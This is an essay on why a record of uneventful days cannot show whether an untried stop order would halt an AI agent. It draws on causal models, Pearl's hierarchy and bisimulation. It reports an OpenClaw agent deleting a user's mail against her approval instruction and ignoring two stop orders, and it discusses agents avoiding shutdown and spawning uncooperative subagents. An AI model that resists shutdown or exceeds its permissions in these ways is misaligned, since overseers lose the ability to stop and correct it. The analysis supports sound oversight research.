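# Why observed trajectories underdetermine a human's unexercised power to intervene

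## What is an unexercised power to intervene?

A person has an unexercised power to intervene if they could have changed the course of events during the observed period but did not. A train passenger has this power while the emergency brake works and nobody pulls it. So does the overseer of an AI system who can order it to stop but never does. The subject belongs to both the philosophy of causation and the study of AI oversight. It matters in practice for oversight because legislators and engineers count on people being able to stop a system, but most observed systems were never stopped.

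The European Union's AI Act, for example, requires that a human overseer be able to interrupt a high-risk system "through a 'stop' button or a similar procedure". *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026), a legal study of such requirements, found no stop in roughly 80% of 1,213 reported incidents of AI harm. This count of actual stops does not show in how many of the other incidents somebody had the power to stop the system.

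Suppose an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks on its own using tools and accounts, runs for 1,000 days. A human operator watches a warning light and would order a stop if it turned red. The light never turns red, so the operator never gives the order. Two rival models of the agent fit what happened on all 1,000 days. In Model W, a stop order would have shut the agent down on any of those days. In Model F, the same order would have failed.

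### The disputed quantity

W and F are world models, which describe the states a system can be in and what follows from each action in each state. A world model covers much more than the history, or trajectory, which is the one sequence of states and actions that actually occurs. Here the history is a thousand repetitions of a green light, no order and a running agent. The red light and the stop order are off-path, meaning they never occur under the observed behaviour. The two models agree throughout the history and differ only off-path.

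A structural causal model makes the disagreement exact. It is a set of equations that gives each variable as a function of its direct causes and background noise. *Human Control* (Carey and Everitt, 2023) uses models of this family to define what it means for a person to control an AI system, and its notation suits the example. The human's request, H, is 0 for an order to stop and 1 otherwise. The system's state, S, is 0 if it has shut down and 1 if it is still running. Leaving noise aside, both models have the same equation for the operator, H = 0 if the light is red and H = 1 otherwise, and they differ in only one equation.

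- Model W: S = H
- Model F: S = 1

Under a green light H is 1, and both lines give S = 1. They do so on every one of the 1,000 days.

The operation do(H=0) represents the untried order by replacing the operator's equation with H = 0, whatever the colour of the light, and leaving every other equation unchanged. Model W then gives S = 0 and Model F gives S = 1. The probability that the system shuts down when someone imposes the stop order from outside, written P(S=0 | do(H=0)), is therefore 1 in W and 0 in F. Intermediate models, such as one in which the order would work six times in ten, fit the record just as well, and more days of the same kind would not help us choose between them.

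The ordinary conditional probability P(S=0 | H=0) can't be used instead, because it is a proportion of the days with a stop order, and there are none. Carey and Everitt call an agent obedient if P(S=0 | do(H=0)) = 1, and obedient "on distribution" if the probability of a stop order occurring with the system still running is zero. An agent that never receives a stop order automatically meets the second, weaker condition. The agent in Model F therefore counts as obedient on distribution for all 1,000 days, although the first order anyone gave it would fail.

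### Five links from trouble to a stop

The claim that the operator "could have stopped" the agent combines several claims. The operator has to learn of the trouble and decide to act, the command has to arrive, the system has to comply, and compliance has to have the intended effect. The intervention fails if any one of these steps fails, and a faulty step can go unnoticed as long as nobody needs to intervene.

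To intervene, a person first has to learn of the trouble. The sensor behind the warning light may have jammed at green on the first morning. If nothing went wrong in the 1,000 days, a jammed sensor and a working one would have given identical readings.

The example assumes that the operator would act on a red light, which is sometimes a poor assumption about a real operator. While the light is green, an operator who would freeze, or wait for a manager to pick up the phone, behaves the same as one who would act. Perez points to aviation, where pilots must break off a landing if the approach becomes unstable but do so in only about 3 percent of unstable approaches. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, describe a slower way for intervention to fail. An organisation can keep its legal authority and its physical access to the off switch while it comes to depend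 on the system for services it cannot get elsewhere, which increases the pressure to leave the system running.

Next, the command has to reach the agent. Suppose the operator's login to the stop console expired on day 40, and nobody found out because nobody tried to log in afterwards. The wording of a command can matter as much as the channel. In February 2026 Summer Yue, a director of alignment at Meta, watched OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, delete mail from her own inbox. According to Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director*, she ordered it to stop twice, in different words, and neither order had any effect. She ended the run by killing the processes on her computer. PC Gamer's *Meta AI safety director watched OpenClaw AI 'speedrun' deleting her inbox* quotes another user's reply that the bare word "stop" would have aborted it. A power to stop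 an agent is thus always a power to stop it by some particular act. Yue could stop OpenClaw from her computer but not with the orders she typed on her phone, though she might have been able to stop it by typing only "stop".

A stop order can also reach an agent intact and fail to stop it. An agent that never received a stop order in training might treat one as just another message and finish its task first. Over 1,000 days without an order, this disposition does not affect anything the agent does. In 2023, Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar formally modeled this problem. They assume that training determines what counts as good performance only in the states the agent visited, and that every goal consistent with the training is equally likely. Under these assumptions, one can construct new situations in which the agent will very probably avoid shutdown.

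Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, rejects the assumption. He argues that present-day systems learn general features such as theft, so a model that would not steal a garden snake is unlikely to steal an albino one. In the same way, an agent with experience of honouring requests to halt would probably honour a new request. This seems right, and it makes Model F less likely for an agent with such experience. But Thorstad accepts that it is reasonable to worry about how little experience of shutdown requests current training provides. His argument also concerns only compliance, so it gives no reason to think that the operator's login still works.

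The last link is the effect of compliance. Suppose the agent long ago handed its nightly reports to a second program. In Model W that program stops when the agent goes silent, and in Model F it keeps working. While the agent is running, the same reports appear every night in both models. Carey and Everitt guard against this case by defining S to equal 0 only if the system and any subagents have shut down. They also distinguish the agent's decision to obey from the shutdown itself, because an agent that has created uncooperative subagents may obey without bringing about a shutdown. Perez adds that someone must separately close each task a halted system has already scheduled and each instruction it has already sent.

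The disputed quantity, P(S=0 | do(H=0)), depends only on the last three links of this chain, because do(H=0) imposes the order and so skips the operator's learning and deciding. The difference can be large. If each link held with a probability of 95 percent given the ones before it (an invented figure), an order would work about 86 percent of the time once given. Trouble would lead to a successful stop only about 77 percent of the time.

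Writers on oversight draw nearly the same distinction. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) separates oversight staff's ability to act, which includes their authority, skill, willingness and grasp of the situation, from whether an intervention is available and viable at the time. In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) name four conditions for an effective overseer. Three concern the person: sufficient knowledge, self-control and fitting intentions. The fourth is causal power over the system or its effects. They call an option that only seems to give the human influence a "pseudo-option", and one of their examples is a malfunctioning stop button. The operator in Model F has a pseudo-option but has had no occasion to notice that it is one.

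### Three questions about one power

"We have always been able to shut it down" can be a claim about at least three things: whether anyone did intervene, whether a shutdown command would work tomorrow, or whether one would have worked last Tuesday. *The Three Layer Causal Hierarchy*, a note on the framework of Judea Pearl's book *Causality*, assigns questions like these to three levels called seeing, doing and imagining. Answering a question at one level requires information from that level or a higher one.

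We can observe whether the operator intervened. The log has H = 1 on each of 1,000 days, so the operator never intervened in that time, and this is true under both Model W and Model F.

Whether a command would work tomorrow is a question about an intervention, expressed by P(S=0 | do(H=0)) for tomorrow's system. Somebody can find out by giving the command. Researchers can do something similar with old logs. *ShutdownMod* (2026) presents a method that inserts a shutdown request into recorded agent runs and tests whether the agent halts or continues. The result describes the agent and the equipment at the time of the test.

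The question about last Tuesday is harder to answer. The operator gave no stop order that day and the agent kept running, but we want to know whether it would have stopped if the operator had given one and everything else about the day had been the same. The probability that it would have stopped is P(S_{H=0} = 0 | H=1, S=1), where S_{H=0} is the value S would have taken under a stop order. Nobody can run Tuesday again. The note on Pearl's hierarchy makes the same point about medicine, where researchers cannot see how patients who received a drug would have fared without it.

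The answers for Tuesday and for tomorrow can differ in either direction. If a network switch was down all Tuesday and a technician replaced it on Wednesday, a command will work tomorrow but would have failed on Tuesday. If a faulty software update is installed tonight, a command could fail tomorrow even though it would have worked on Tuesday. Inferring from a successful command tomorrow that one would have worked on Tuesday therefore requires assuming that nothing relevant changed in between.

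Often that assumption is safe. Perez recounts an accident in February 2026 at a station in Somerville, Massachusetts, where a man fell at the foot of an escalator shortly before five in the morning and his clothing caught in the steps. Riders passed him for more than twenty minutes without pressing the marked stop button. A transit employee stopped the escalator at 5:21, and the man died ten days later. Few people would doubt that the button would have worked at five o'clock. Nobody pressed it then, so their confidence rests on knowing how escalators work and assuming that this one was in the same condition at five as at 5:21. With AI systems there is usually less evidence for such a judgement. To assess whether anything could have stopped the incidents that had no stop, Perez relied on two language models that coded the incident reports under a protocol fixed in advance. Their answers are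 judgements about events that did not happen, and they need more support than the count of stops does.

### The day the command is for

This matters because people usually need a safeguard on a day unlike those on record. In the example, that is the day of the red light, so the operator most needs to know the probability that an imposed order works given that the light is red. Whatever turns the light red might also overload the network that carries the order, or it might be a change in the agent itself.

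Yue's inbox is a small real example. Hindustan Times' *Meta AI safety researcher recalls moment OpenClaw agent deleted her emails* reproduces posts in which she explained that she had told OpenClaw to suggest what to delete and do nothing until she approved, and that this had worked for weeks on a practice inbox. Her real inbox was far larger. It filled the agent's working memory and triggered compaction, which condenses earlier material to make room, and the agent lost the instruction to wait for approval. The practice inbox was too small to cause this, so weeks of good results there did not show what the agent would do with mail she wanted to keep.

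## How can two models fit every observation and disagree about an untried command?

Like Yue's weeks with the practice inbox, the 1,000-day record of the example agent leaves out the one event that matters, which here is a stop order. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising probabilities in the light of evidence, shows that more days of the same kind do not fill the gap. In terms of odds, the rule is:

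P(W | record) / P(F | record) = [P(W) / P(F)] × [P(record | W) / P(record | F)]

The last factor, the likelihood ratio, compares how probable the record is under each model. Suppose the light stays green on any given day with probability g, independently of other days. In Model W, a green light leads to no order, and without an order the agent keeps running, so a day like those on record has probability g. Model F gives the same probability, because its equation for the agent, S = 1, differs from Model W's, S = H, only when H = 0. A thousand such days have probability g^1000 under both models, so the likelihood ratio is 1. The record therefore leaves a person's odds between W and F unchanged, whether they began even or at nine to one in favour of W. The ratio would still be 1 after 10,000 such days.

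The operator does have good reason to think that red lights are rare, because a run of 1,000 green days would have had less than a 5 percent chance if g were below about 0.997. But this is evidence about how often the operator will need the stop order, not about what the order would do. People easily confuse the two, because "nothing has gone wrong in nearly three years" sounds like evidence that the safeguards work.

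The argument depends on g being the same in both models. Suppose we believed that agents that ignore stop orders also cause more trouble, so that the daily chance of a red light is 1 in 1,000 under F and 1 in 10,000 under W. Then 1,000 green days would move the odds from even to about 2.5 to 1 in favour of W. That shift comes entirely from the assumed link between ignoring orders and causing trouble, which the record does not support.

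### Rare orders and impossible ones

An order that nobody has given yet may just be rare. Suppose the light has a 1 in 2,000 chance of turning red each day. The chance of 1,000 green days in a row is then about 61 percent, and anyone who waits long enough will see a red light and a stop order. On that day the agent shuts down if W is true and keeps running if F is true, so a single observation rules out one of the models.

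But if the sensor has jammed at green, the probability of an order is zero, so waiting longer will not produce one. This violates positivity, the statistical condition that every relevant action or state must have more than zero probability of occurring in the data.

The operator can't tell from the record which of these situations they are in, since 1,000 green days are certain with a jammed sensor and fairly likely with a working one. If the operator knows that red lights should come about once in 2,000 days, the evidence favours a jam by nearly 150 to 1 after 10,000 green days. A red light would decide between W and F, but by then the operator already needs the order to work.

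### Twenty stops that all worked

Many overseers have given some stop orders. Suppose the operator ordered a stop on 20 of the 1,000 days, and the agent shut down every time and kept running on the other 980 days. The conditional probability P(S=0 | H=0) is now defined and equals 20/20, or 1. Without further assumptions, the record supports a much weaker claim than P(S=0 | do(H=0)) = 1.

To leave sampling error aside, treat the proportions on record as exact probabilities, so that P(H=0) = 0.02 and P(H=1) = 0.98. As before, S_{H=0} is the state the agent would be in under a stop order. We can divide the disputed probability between the days with an order and the days without one:

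P(S=0 | do(H=0)) = P(S_{H=0}=0, H=0) + P(S_{H=0}=0, H=1)

On days when the operator did order a stop, the outcome under an order is just the actual outcome. The term with H=0 is therefore P(S=0, H=0), which is 0.02. The term with H=1 concerns the 980 days without an order, and nobody saw what an order would have done on those days. All we know is that this term is at least 0 and at most P(H=1). It follows that

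P(S=0, H=0) ≤ P(S=0 | do(H=0)) ≤ P(S=0, H=0) + P(H=1),

which here means between 0.02 and 1.00. The width of the interval is always P(H=1), the share of days without an order. This is why 20,000 successful stops in a million days would give exactly the same interval as 20 in 1,000. An operator who ordered a stop every second day, always with success, could narrow it to between 0.5 and 1. With no orders at all it runs from 0 to 1.

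Model W sits at the top of the interval. A new version of Model F sits at the bottom. Suppose the agent works through long jobs and shuts itself down whenever it finishes one. The operator watches a progress bar and, out of habit, orders a stop just as the job ends. Let C be 1 on days when the agent is finishing and 0 otherwise. The equations are:

- Operator: H = 0 if C = 1, and H = 1 otherwise
- Agent: S = 0 if C = 1, and S = 1 otherwise

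The order H does not appear in the agent's equation, so it has no effect. Yet if the agent finishes a job on 20 of the 1,000 days, the order and the shutdown occur together on those 20 days and neither occurs on the other 980, as in the record. If the order were imposed every day, the agent would still shut down only on the days it finished a job, so P(S=0 | do(H=0)) is 0.02. Statisticians call C a confounder, a common cause that makes two things occur together although neither affects the other.

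Mixed models give the probabilities in between. If the order also worked on half of the days when the agent is in the middle of a job, the probability would be 0.02 + 0.49 = 0.51, and the record would be the same. No analysis of the same two columns of data can therefore narrow the interval. A log of what the agent was doing at the time of each stop would help, because a few stops in the middle of a job would rule out this particular rival. Rivals with a different common cause would remain.

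The gap between the two probabilities can be large even without such an extreme model. *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2020) describes an invented population in which a quarter of patients are naturally resistant to a disease. Physicians give a drug mostly to patients with a symptom that only resistant patients show. Every resistant patient who takes the drug survives, and every other patient who takes it dies. About 74 percent of the patients who receive the drug survive, but only 25 percent would if everyone had to take it. From the observed figures alone, we can conclude only that this second number lies between 21.5 and 92.5 percent.

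### The causal hierarchy theorem

Rivals like these are not limited to models with two or three variables. Bareinboim and colleagues prove this in their causal hierarchy theorem, which concerns the three levels of Pearl's framework: seeing, doing and imagining. For almost any structural causal model, knowing every answer at one level still leaves some answers at a higher level open.

The theorem concerns all structural causal models without causal loops over a fixed, finite set of observed variables. For two such models M and M′, M ~i M′ means that the same level-i statements are true in both. A higher level j *collapses* to level i relative to a model M* if every model M with M* ~i M also satisfies M* ~j M. The facts about M* at level i then determine all the facts at level j. According to the theorem, the set of models relative to which any collapse occurs has Lebesgue measure zero.

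Lebesgue measure generalises length, area and volume. Here it applies to a space in which each point stands for a class of models that agree at all three levels. "Almost any model" means any model outside a set with no volume in this space. If we drew a model at random from any smooth distribution over the space, the probability that it had a collapse would be zero. Such models still exist, just as a line on a sheet of paper exists although it has no area. In *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference*, Ibeling and Icard (2021) reach a similar result for the step from experiments to counterfactuals, using a definition of negligible size that does not depend on volume. They also show that no statistical test could verify an assumption strong enough to justify that step in general.

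For the step from seeing to doing, Bareinboim and colleagues show that this collapse never happens, even in exceptional cases, because every model has a rival with the same observations but different effects of intervention. If the observed variables depend on one another, we can build the rival by letting a single hidden variable set them all. The observations stay the same, but forcing one variable to a new value no longer changes any other. The agent that stops because it is finishing is such a rival, with C as the hidden variable.

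If the observed variables are independent, the rival has to contain an effect that does not show. Bareinboim and colleagues give an example with a treatment X and a recovery Y. In the original model two separate fair coins, U1 and U2, decide who gets the treatment and who recovers, so the treatment does nothing. In the rival model, patients get the treatment only when the two coins match. They recover if U1 is 1, and the treatment also saves patients for whom U1 is 0 and U2 is 1. The four equally likely cases in the rival model are:

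| U1 | U2 | Treated? | Recovers? | Would recover if treated? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | yes | no | no |
| 0 | 1 | no | no | yes |
| 1 | 0 | no | yes | yes |
| 1 | 1 | yes | yes | yes |

In the rival model, half of the treated patients and half of the untreated ones recover, as in the original. But if everyone received the treatment, three quarters would recover in the rival model and only half in the original. Only the patients in the second row would benefit, and they never get the treatment. Model W has the same structure on the original record of 1,000 days without an order, since the order would have an effect on exactly the days when nobody gives it.

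The theorem guarantees only that observations leave *some* question about interventions open, and it might not be the one about the stop order. But the bounds above show that P(S=0 | do(H=0)) is open whenever there are any days without an order.

### An error that more data cannot remove

The rival models so far could have any causal structure. An engineer usually knows more, such as which components feed into which. Khanzadeh, Platnick and colleagues (2026), in *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models*, study a learner who knows the direct causes of every variable and the form of the noise. The learner only has to fill in a table for each variable, giving its value for every combination of values of its direct causes. They call each table entry a cell.

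Suppose the agent's state depends on whether there is a stop order, whether the agent is in the middle of a job, and whether the network is overloaded, so its table has eight cells. If nobody orders a stop in 1,000 days but the other two conditions occur in every combination, the data fill four cells and leave the four with a stop order empty. Each empty cell could contain a shutdown or a running agent, so 2^4 = 16 tables fit the data. These include Model W, Model F, a model in which the order fails only on an overloaded network, and one in which it works only between jobs. In general, m empty cells leave 2^m models. Without noise, all of them fit the data perfectly and have the same likelihood. Twenty stops that all came between jobs on a quiet network would fill only one more cell and leave eight tables.

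More data will eventually fill a cell that is rare, but never one that has probability zero under the observed behaviour. If the sensor has jammed, every cell with a stop order has probability zero. Khanzadeh and colleagues' Theorem 1, which they call the observational floor, gives the size of the error these permanently empty cells cause.

Let R(P, P′) be the share of permitted interventions on which the models P and P′ give different answers. A learner is any procedure, with or without randomness, that turns the observed data into a guess, G. The theorem is that, for at least one model P* that fits the data,

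expected value of R(G, P*) ≥ ½ × the largest R(P, P′) between any two models that fit the data.

If any two models P and P′ both fit the observations, the learner sees the same data whichever is true, and so makes the same guess G, or random guesses with the same probabilities. Wherever P and P′ disagree on an intervention, the guess must disagree with at least one of them, so R(G, P) + R(G, P′) is at least R(P, P′). The guess's average error is therefore at least half of R(P, P′) under at least one of the two models, however many observations the learner has. Khanzadeh and colleagues disclose that they used generative AI as an aid for their proofs, but this one is short enough to check by hand.

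In the running example, the only permitted intervention is do(H=0), and W and F disagree about it, so the floor is one half. Someone who answers "W" with probability q is wrong with probability q if F is true and 1 − q if W is true, and the larger of these is always at least one half. In the eight-cell example, suppose we ask about a stop order in each of the four combinations of job and network, and the data have filled one of those cells. The tables that still fit the data can disagree about at most three of the four combinations, which lowers the floor to 3/8.

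The floor limits what a learner can guarantee, not how often it will be right. An operator who always answers "W" makes no errors if W is true, but would give the same answer on the same data if F were true. The problem also arises in trained models, not only in empty tables drawn up by hand. Khanzadeh and colleagues trained image classifiers on up to 60,000 pictures, and the classifiers made no errors on further pictures of the same sort but broke the intended rule on 26 percent of small edits.

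### How much stays open

Emadi (2026), in *The Causal Description Gap*, asks how much information is missing when someone knows everything about the observations and nothing else. Emadi counts the different sets of answers about interventions that fit the same observations. The base-2 logarithm of that count is roughly the number of extra bits needed to describe the right answers.

One of the constructions uses rooted trees. Each day, a console, a relay and an agent are either all on or all off, with equal probability. A fair coin sets the state of one device, the root, and each of the others directly copies one device. Nine arrangements fit this behaviour. Six are chains, one for each order of the three devices, and in the other three, both non-root devices copy the root.

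Would forcing the console off turn the agent off? It would if the agent copies the console, either directly or through the relay. This is true in four of the nine arrangements:

- The relay copies the console and the agent copies the relay.
- The agent copies the console and the relay copies the agent.
- The console copies the relay and the agent copies the console.
- The relay and the agent both copy the console.

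In the other five, the agent would still be on half the time. An observer who had seen the console and the agent go off together on hundreds of days could not tell these cases apart. With n devices there are n^(n−1) possible arrangements, and identifying the right one takes about (n−1) log₂ n bits. For ten devices, that is a billion arrangements and about 30 bits.

In a two-layer construction, even more models can fit the same observations. It has one power supply, m switches and m machines. A fair coin turns the supply on or off, and every switch copies the supply. A machine is on only if the supply and every switch wired to it are on. With two switches and two machines, there are four possible wires, each present or absent, so there are 16 possible wirings. Unless somebody intervenes, the supply, switches and machines are always in the same state under all 16. If somebody forces one switch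 off, the machines wired to it are always off, while the others are still on half the time. Forcing off each switch in turn would therefore reveal the whole wiring, which is impossible to learn by observation alone.

With m switches, there are 2^(m²) possible wirings. Emadi proves that if all are equally likely, a sample of observations of any size contains no information about which is the true one. Someone with only such a sample can get every interventional answer right with probability at most 2^(−m²). This limit is 1 in 16 for two switches, 1 in 512 for three, and less than 1 in 10^30 for ten. The last number is so small because every wire must be right at once, although a blind guess about any single wire is right half the time.

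Emadi also considers a machine whose response to its switch being off is uncertain. Without an intervention, a switch is never off while the supply is on. We can therefore suppose that a machine in this state stays on with any probability q, and the model will still fit every observation. If somebody forces the switch off, the machine will be on with probability q/2, because the supply is on half the time. The intermediate models of the stop order, such as the one in which it works six times in ten, are possible for the same reason.

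### Are these only worst cases?

The central results don't depend on systems made of coins and perfect copies, or on anyone designing a system to fool an observer. Some of the other results do, so it is fair to object that real systems aren't like that.

Every structural causal model has an alternative that predicts the same observations but different effects of intervention. For every value within the assumption-free bounds, some model that fits the record gives that value. W and F have equal likelihood solely because they agree about everything that happened.

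Other results, including the full three-level hierarchy theorem, hold generically, meaning that any exceptions require an exact numerical coincidence. Emadi gives another such result for observations in which every combination of values has a positive probability. For almost any such distribution over n variables, we can put the variables in any causal order and build a model that reproduces the observations, and each of the n! orders gives different answers about interventions. The problem therefore arises even when stop commands and shutdowns are imperfectly correlated. In one model of such a record, the command causes the shutdown. In another, the agent shuts down first and the operator then enters a stop command to keep the log tidy.

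Emadi's figures for the amount of missing information are less general. They hold with high probability *within* each constructed family. For example, fewer than one in a thousand wirings can be described in fewer than about m² − 10 bits. But there is no evidence that real control systems resemble random draws from these families. The 2^(−m²) limit also assumes that every wiring is equally likely, which is implausible for equipment that somebody installed on purpose. Khanzadeh and colleagues' error floor is instead a worst-case result. It guarantees a large error under at least one of the models that fit, but not necessarily under the others.

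I think the objection therefore undermines the most dramatic numbers but not the claim that W and F fit equally well. An engineer who built the stop circuit may reasonably start at 99 to 1 in favour of W. After 1,000 quiet days the odds are still 99 to 1, still based on the engineer's knowledge of the circuit and any tests of it. Even a correct wiring diagram may not be enough to determine what an untried command would do. Emadi shows that it is enough when the noise terms are independent and every state has a positive probability, but in the running example the state with a stop order may have zero probability.

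## Do the possible histories settle which options are open at each moment?

The 1,000-day record leaves the effect of a stop order open because it contains too few histories. A complete list of the histories the agent could produce, including those with a stop order, would decide between Model W and Model F, because only W has a history in which a shutdown follows an order. But some systems have the same list of possible histories and still differ in whether a stop is available at a given moment.

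### One list of histories, two agents

Computer scientists who study interacting programs describe them in a compact notation. Each word names an action, a dot means "and then", and a plus sign means that either of two continuations can happen. (The notation leaves open whether the operator, the agent or chance picks between them, which matters for control.) Here are two agents in this notation:

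- Reliable agent: start.(work + stop)
- Unreliable agent: start.work + start.stop

After the reliable agent starts, it can either work or stop. The unreliable agent can start in two ways that look the same from outside. For example, it might load one of two configuration files each morning. With one file it can only work, and with the other it can only stop.

Both agents have the same two possible histories, "start, work" and "start, stop". This makes them trace equivalent, which Bloom, Istrail and Meyer (2003), in *Bisimulation Can't Be Traced*, define as having the same set of traces. A trace is a sequence of visible actions that continues until the system can do nothing more. Suppose the unreliable agent loaded the work-only file last Tuesday. Nobody could have stopped it that day, even though "start, stop" is one of its possible histories. The list of histories shows that a stop can follow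 a start, but not that one could have followed Tuesday's start.

This gap appears only if the same action can lead to different states. Van Glabbeek's *The Linear Time* compares fifteen standards for treating two processes as the same, and they all agree on deterministic processes, in which an action never has more than one possible result. The actions so far then determine the current state, so the histories that continue from that point show every option open there. W and F are deterministic if we ignore noise, so a complete list of possible histories would distinguish them. In the unreliable agent, "start" can lead to either of two states, and the list does not show which one the agent is in.

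### The matching game

Bisimulation is a stricter standard of sameness that takes the options at each moment into account. In the definition that Bloom and colleagues use, a relation between systems is a bisimulation if, whenever it links P to Q, the following holds for every action a:

- If P can do a and become P′, then Q can do a and become some Q′ that the relation links to P′.
- If Q can do a and become Q′, then P can do a and become some P′ that the relation links to Q′.

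P and Q are bisimilar if some bisimulation links them.

The definition is easier to follow as a game between an attacker and a defender. In each round, the attacker picks either system and makes a move in it, and the defender must then make a move with the same name in the other system. The attacker wins if the defender ever has no matching move; otherwise the defender wins. Two systems are bisimilar exactly when the defender can always win.

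For the reliable and unreliable agents, the attacker can win in two rounds:

1. The attacker plays "start" in the reliable agent. The defender has to play "start" in the unreliable agent, and must choose one of its two files.
2. If the defender chose the work-only file, the attacker plays "stop" in the reliable agent. If the defender chose the stop-only file, the attacker plays "work". The defender can't match either move.

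A short formula expresses the difference. The formula ⟨stop⟩true holds in a state if at least one stop move is available there, and [start]φ holds if φ is true after every possible start. The formula

[start]⟨stop⟩true

therefore means that a stop is available after every start. It is true of the reliable agent but false of the unreliable one, which sometimes starts with the work-only file. The weaker formula ⟨start⟩⟨stop⟩true, which means that a stop is available after at least one possible start, is true of both.

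Matthew Hennessy and Robin Milner, who devised this logic, proved that if each state has only finitely many possible next moves, two systems are bisimilar if and only if they satisfy the same formulas. So if two such systems are not bisimilar, some formula describing which moves are possible after which others will be true of one system and false of the other.

### "It will stop" and "it can still stop"

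Engineers who check designs mathematically use two families of logic to describe behaviour over time. A linear-time formula describes a single history, and a system satisfies it if all the system's histories do. A branching-time formula can also describe the alternatives open at each point in a history.

An overseer might want a guarantee that a stop is always still reachable. In the branching-time logic CTL, this is AG EF stopped. AG means "in every state the system can reach", and EF means "there is some way to continue that eventually leads to". Linear-time logic has no equivalent formula, as longer-running versions of the two agents show:

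- On each day after it starts, the long-running reliable agent can either work or stop for good.
- The long-running unreliable agent may start in the same way, but it may also load a file with which it can only work, every day, for ever.

Each of the reliable agent's histories begins with a start, followed either by any number of days of work and then a stop, or by endless work. The unreliable agent has the same histories, because its bad file can produce only endless work, which is also possible for the reliable agent. Every linear-time formula is therefore true of both agents or false of both. But AG EF stopped is true only of the reliable agent, so no linear-time formula is equivalent to it.

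The closest claim linear-time logic can express is that every history eventually reaches a stop. This is false of both agents, since either might work forever. It is also a different claim, about whether the agent will stop rather than whether it can.

AG EF stopped is a weak guarantee. It holds even for an agent that can stop only after finishing a year-long job, since a stop is still reachable throughout the year. To require that a stop be available as the next step, we need something closer to [start]⟨stop⟩true.

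### What an agent can refuse

We can tell the reliable agent from the unreliable one by comparing what each can refuse to do, without using full bisimulation. Van Glabbeek explains this with an imaginary machine that has a display showing the current action and a switch for each action, which the observer uses to make that action free or blocked. The machine chooses its own path but can perform only free actions. If everything it could do next is blocked, it stalls and the display goes blank. The observer then records the actions so far and the set of free actions, which the machine has refused. These form a failure pair, and two systems are failures equivalent if they have the same failure pairs.

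To test the two agents, the observer lets each one start, then allows only "stop". The reliable agent always stops. The unreliable agent stalls whenever it has loaded the work-only file, so the pair (start, {stop}) is a failure pair only for that agent. The test works because the observer blocks work, so if an agent doesn't stop, it can't be because it could have stopped but worked instead.

Other agents can refuse exactly the same things and still fail to be bisimilar:

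- Late-deciding agent: launch.(review.stop + review.work)
- Early-deciding agent: launch.review.stop + launch.review.work

Both agents launch, go through a review, and then either stop or work. After launching, each can refuse everything except a review. After the review, each is in a state where it can only stop or in one where it can only work, so it may refuse either. Their failure pairs are therefore the same. The only difference is that the late-deciding agent's outcome is settled at the review and the early-deciding agent's at the launch.

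In the matching game, the attacker launches the late-deciding agent. The defender must launch the early-deciding agent on one of its two paths. If it is the path to a stop, the attacker plays the review that leads to work. The defender can match the review but not the "work" that comes next. If the defender chose the path to work, the attacker wins in the same way with a stop. The formula that separates the agents is

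[launch]⟨review⟩⟨stop⟩true,

which means that after every launch there is some possible review that leaves a stop available. This is true of the late-deciding agent. It is false of the early-deciding agent, because some of its launches have already ruled out a stop. Two established languages for concurrent programs disagree about such a pair. As Bloom and colleagues point out, CSP treats the two as the same process and CCS treats them as different.

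The difference matters in practice to somebody who could influence the review, because after the launch they can still influence only the late-deciding agent's decision.

The difference disappears, however, if the plus signs only express our ignorance. Van Glabbeek describes Veglioni and De Nicola's possible worlds semantics, which treats a nondeterministic process as a set of deterministic ones. On this reading, the late-deciding agent is either launch.review.stop or launch.review.work, and we don't know which. The same is true of the early-deciding agent.

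The reliable and unreliable agents remain different on this reading. The reliable agent is already deterministic and has both options open after it starts. The unreliable agent becomes two possible agents with one option each. This reading suits the running example, in which the operator faces one definite agent and doesn't know whether W or F describes it. It keeps the distinction the operator needs between having a stop available and not having one.

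### The objection that bisimulation is too strict

Bloom and colleagues argue that bisimulation separates some processes that no ordinary observation could tell apart. In their view, two programs should count as different only if a difference can appear "at the terminal". They consider a tester who can put a process inside any larger program and watch the resulting actions, where the program may use any operations defined by a broad class of well-structured rules called GSOS. They prove that even this tester cannot distinguish some pairs of processes that are not bisimilar.

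Their example corresponds to comparing the late-deciding agent with a third one:

- Mixed agent: launch.(review.stop + review.work) + launch.review.work

The mixed agent can launch just like the late-deciding agent, or onto a path that leads only to work and rules out a stop, so [launch]⟨review⟩⟨stop⟩true is false of it. The attacker can win the matching game, but only by changing systems partway through. The attacker launches the mixed agent onto the work-only path, and the defender launches the late-deciding agent. The attacker then switches to the late-deciding agent and plays the review that leads to a stop, followed by the stop, which the defender can't match.

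A tester has no such advantage, because any test result is possible with either the mixed agent or the late-deciding agent. The mixed agent can do whatever the late-deciding agent does by launching in the same way. If the mixed agent takes the work-only path, the late-deciding agent could still have behaved the same way, since its review might lead to work. The proof does not cover the early-deciding agent, which a tester can distinguish from the late-deciding one by copying the agent just after launch and running both copies.

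Several researchers have looked for tests that would justify bisimulation. Milner imagined an observer who controls all the conditions that settle a process's choices (he called them the weather) and tries every one. Samson Abramsky designed a set of test protocols that captures bisimulation. Larsen and Skou proposed using probability. If every possible move has some chance of occurring, an observer who repeats a test often enough will probably see them all. Suppose the late-deciding agent's reviews lead to a stop half the time. The chance that 20 reruns from the same point after launch would all end in work is then less than one in a million. A tester who saw that result would have strong evidence, though not proof, that a stop was impossible from that point.

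Bloom and colleagues doubt that these observers are realistic or that the protocols have enough structure to count as reasonable operations on programs. Van Glabbeek adds that an observer with the powers Larsen and Skou assume could learn more than bisimulation captures, including the probability of each move. Bisimulation would then be too coarse for that observer, although it is too fine for an ordinary one. Groote and Vaandrager tried a different class of rules for building larger programs, and bisimulation still distinguished some processes that no program built with those rules could tell apart.

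The objection is convincing against bisimulation as a definition of when two programs are the same, but it is weaker when engineers use bisimulation to prove that a design is safe. Bloom and colleagues defend this use. Bloom used bisimulation to verify a method for compiling programs into silicon chips, and found the proof no harder than one for a weaker standard. If an engineer can prove that an agent's design is bisimilar to a specification in which a stop is always available, then a stop is always available in the design. The objection also does not affect the contrast between the reliable and unreliable agents, because an observer with a few switches can reveal that difference.

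### How far apart are W and F?

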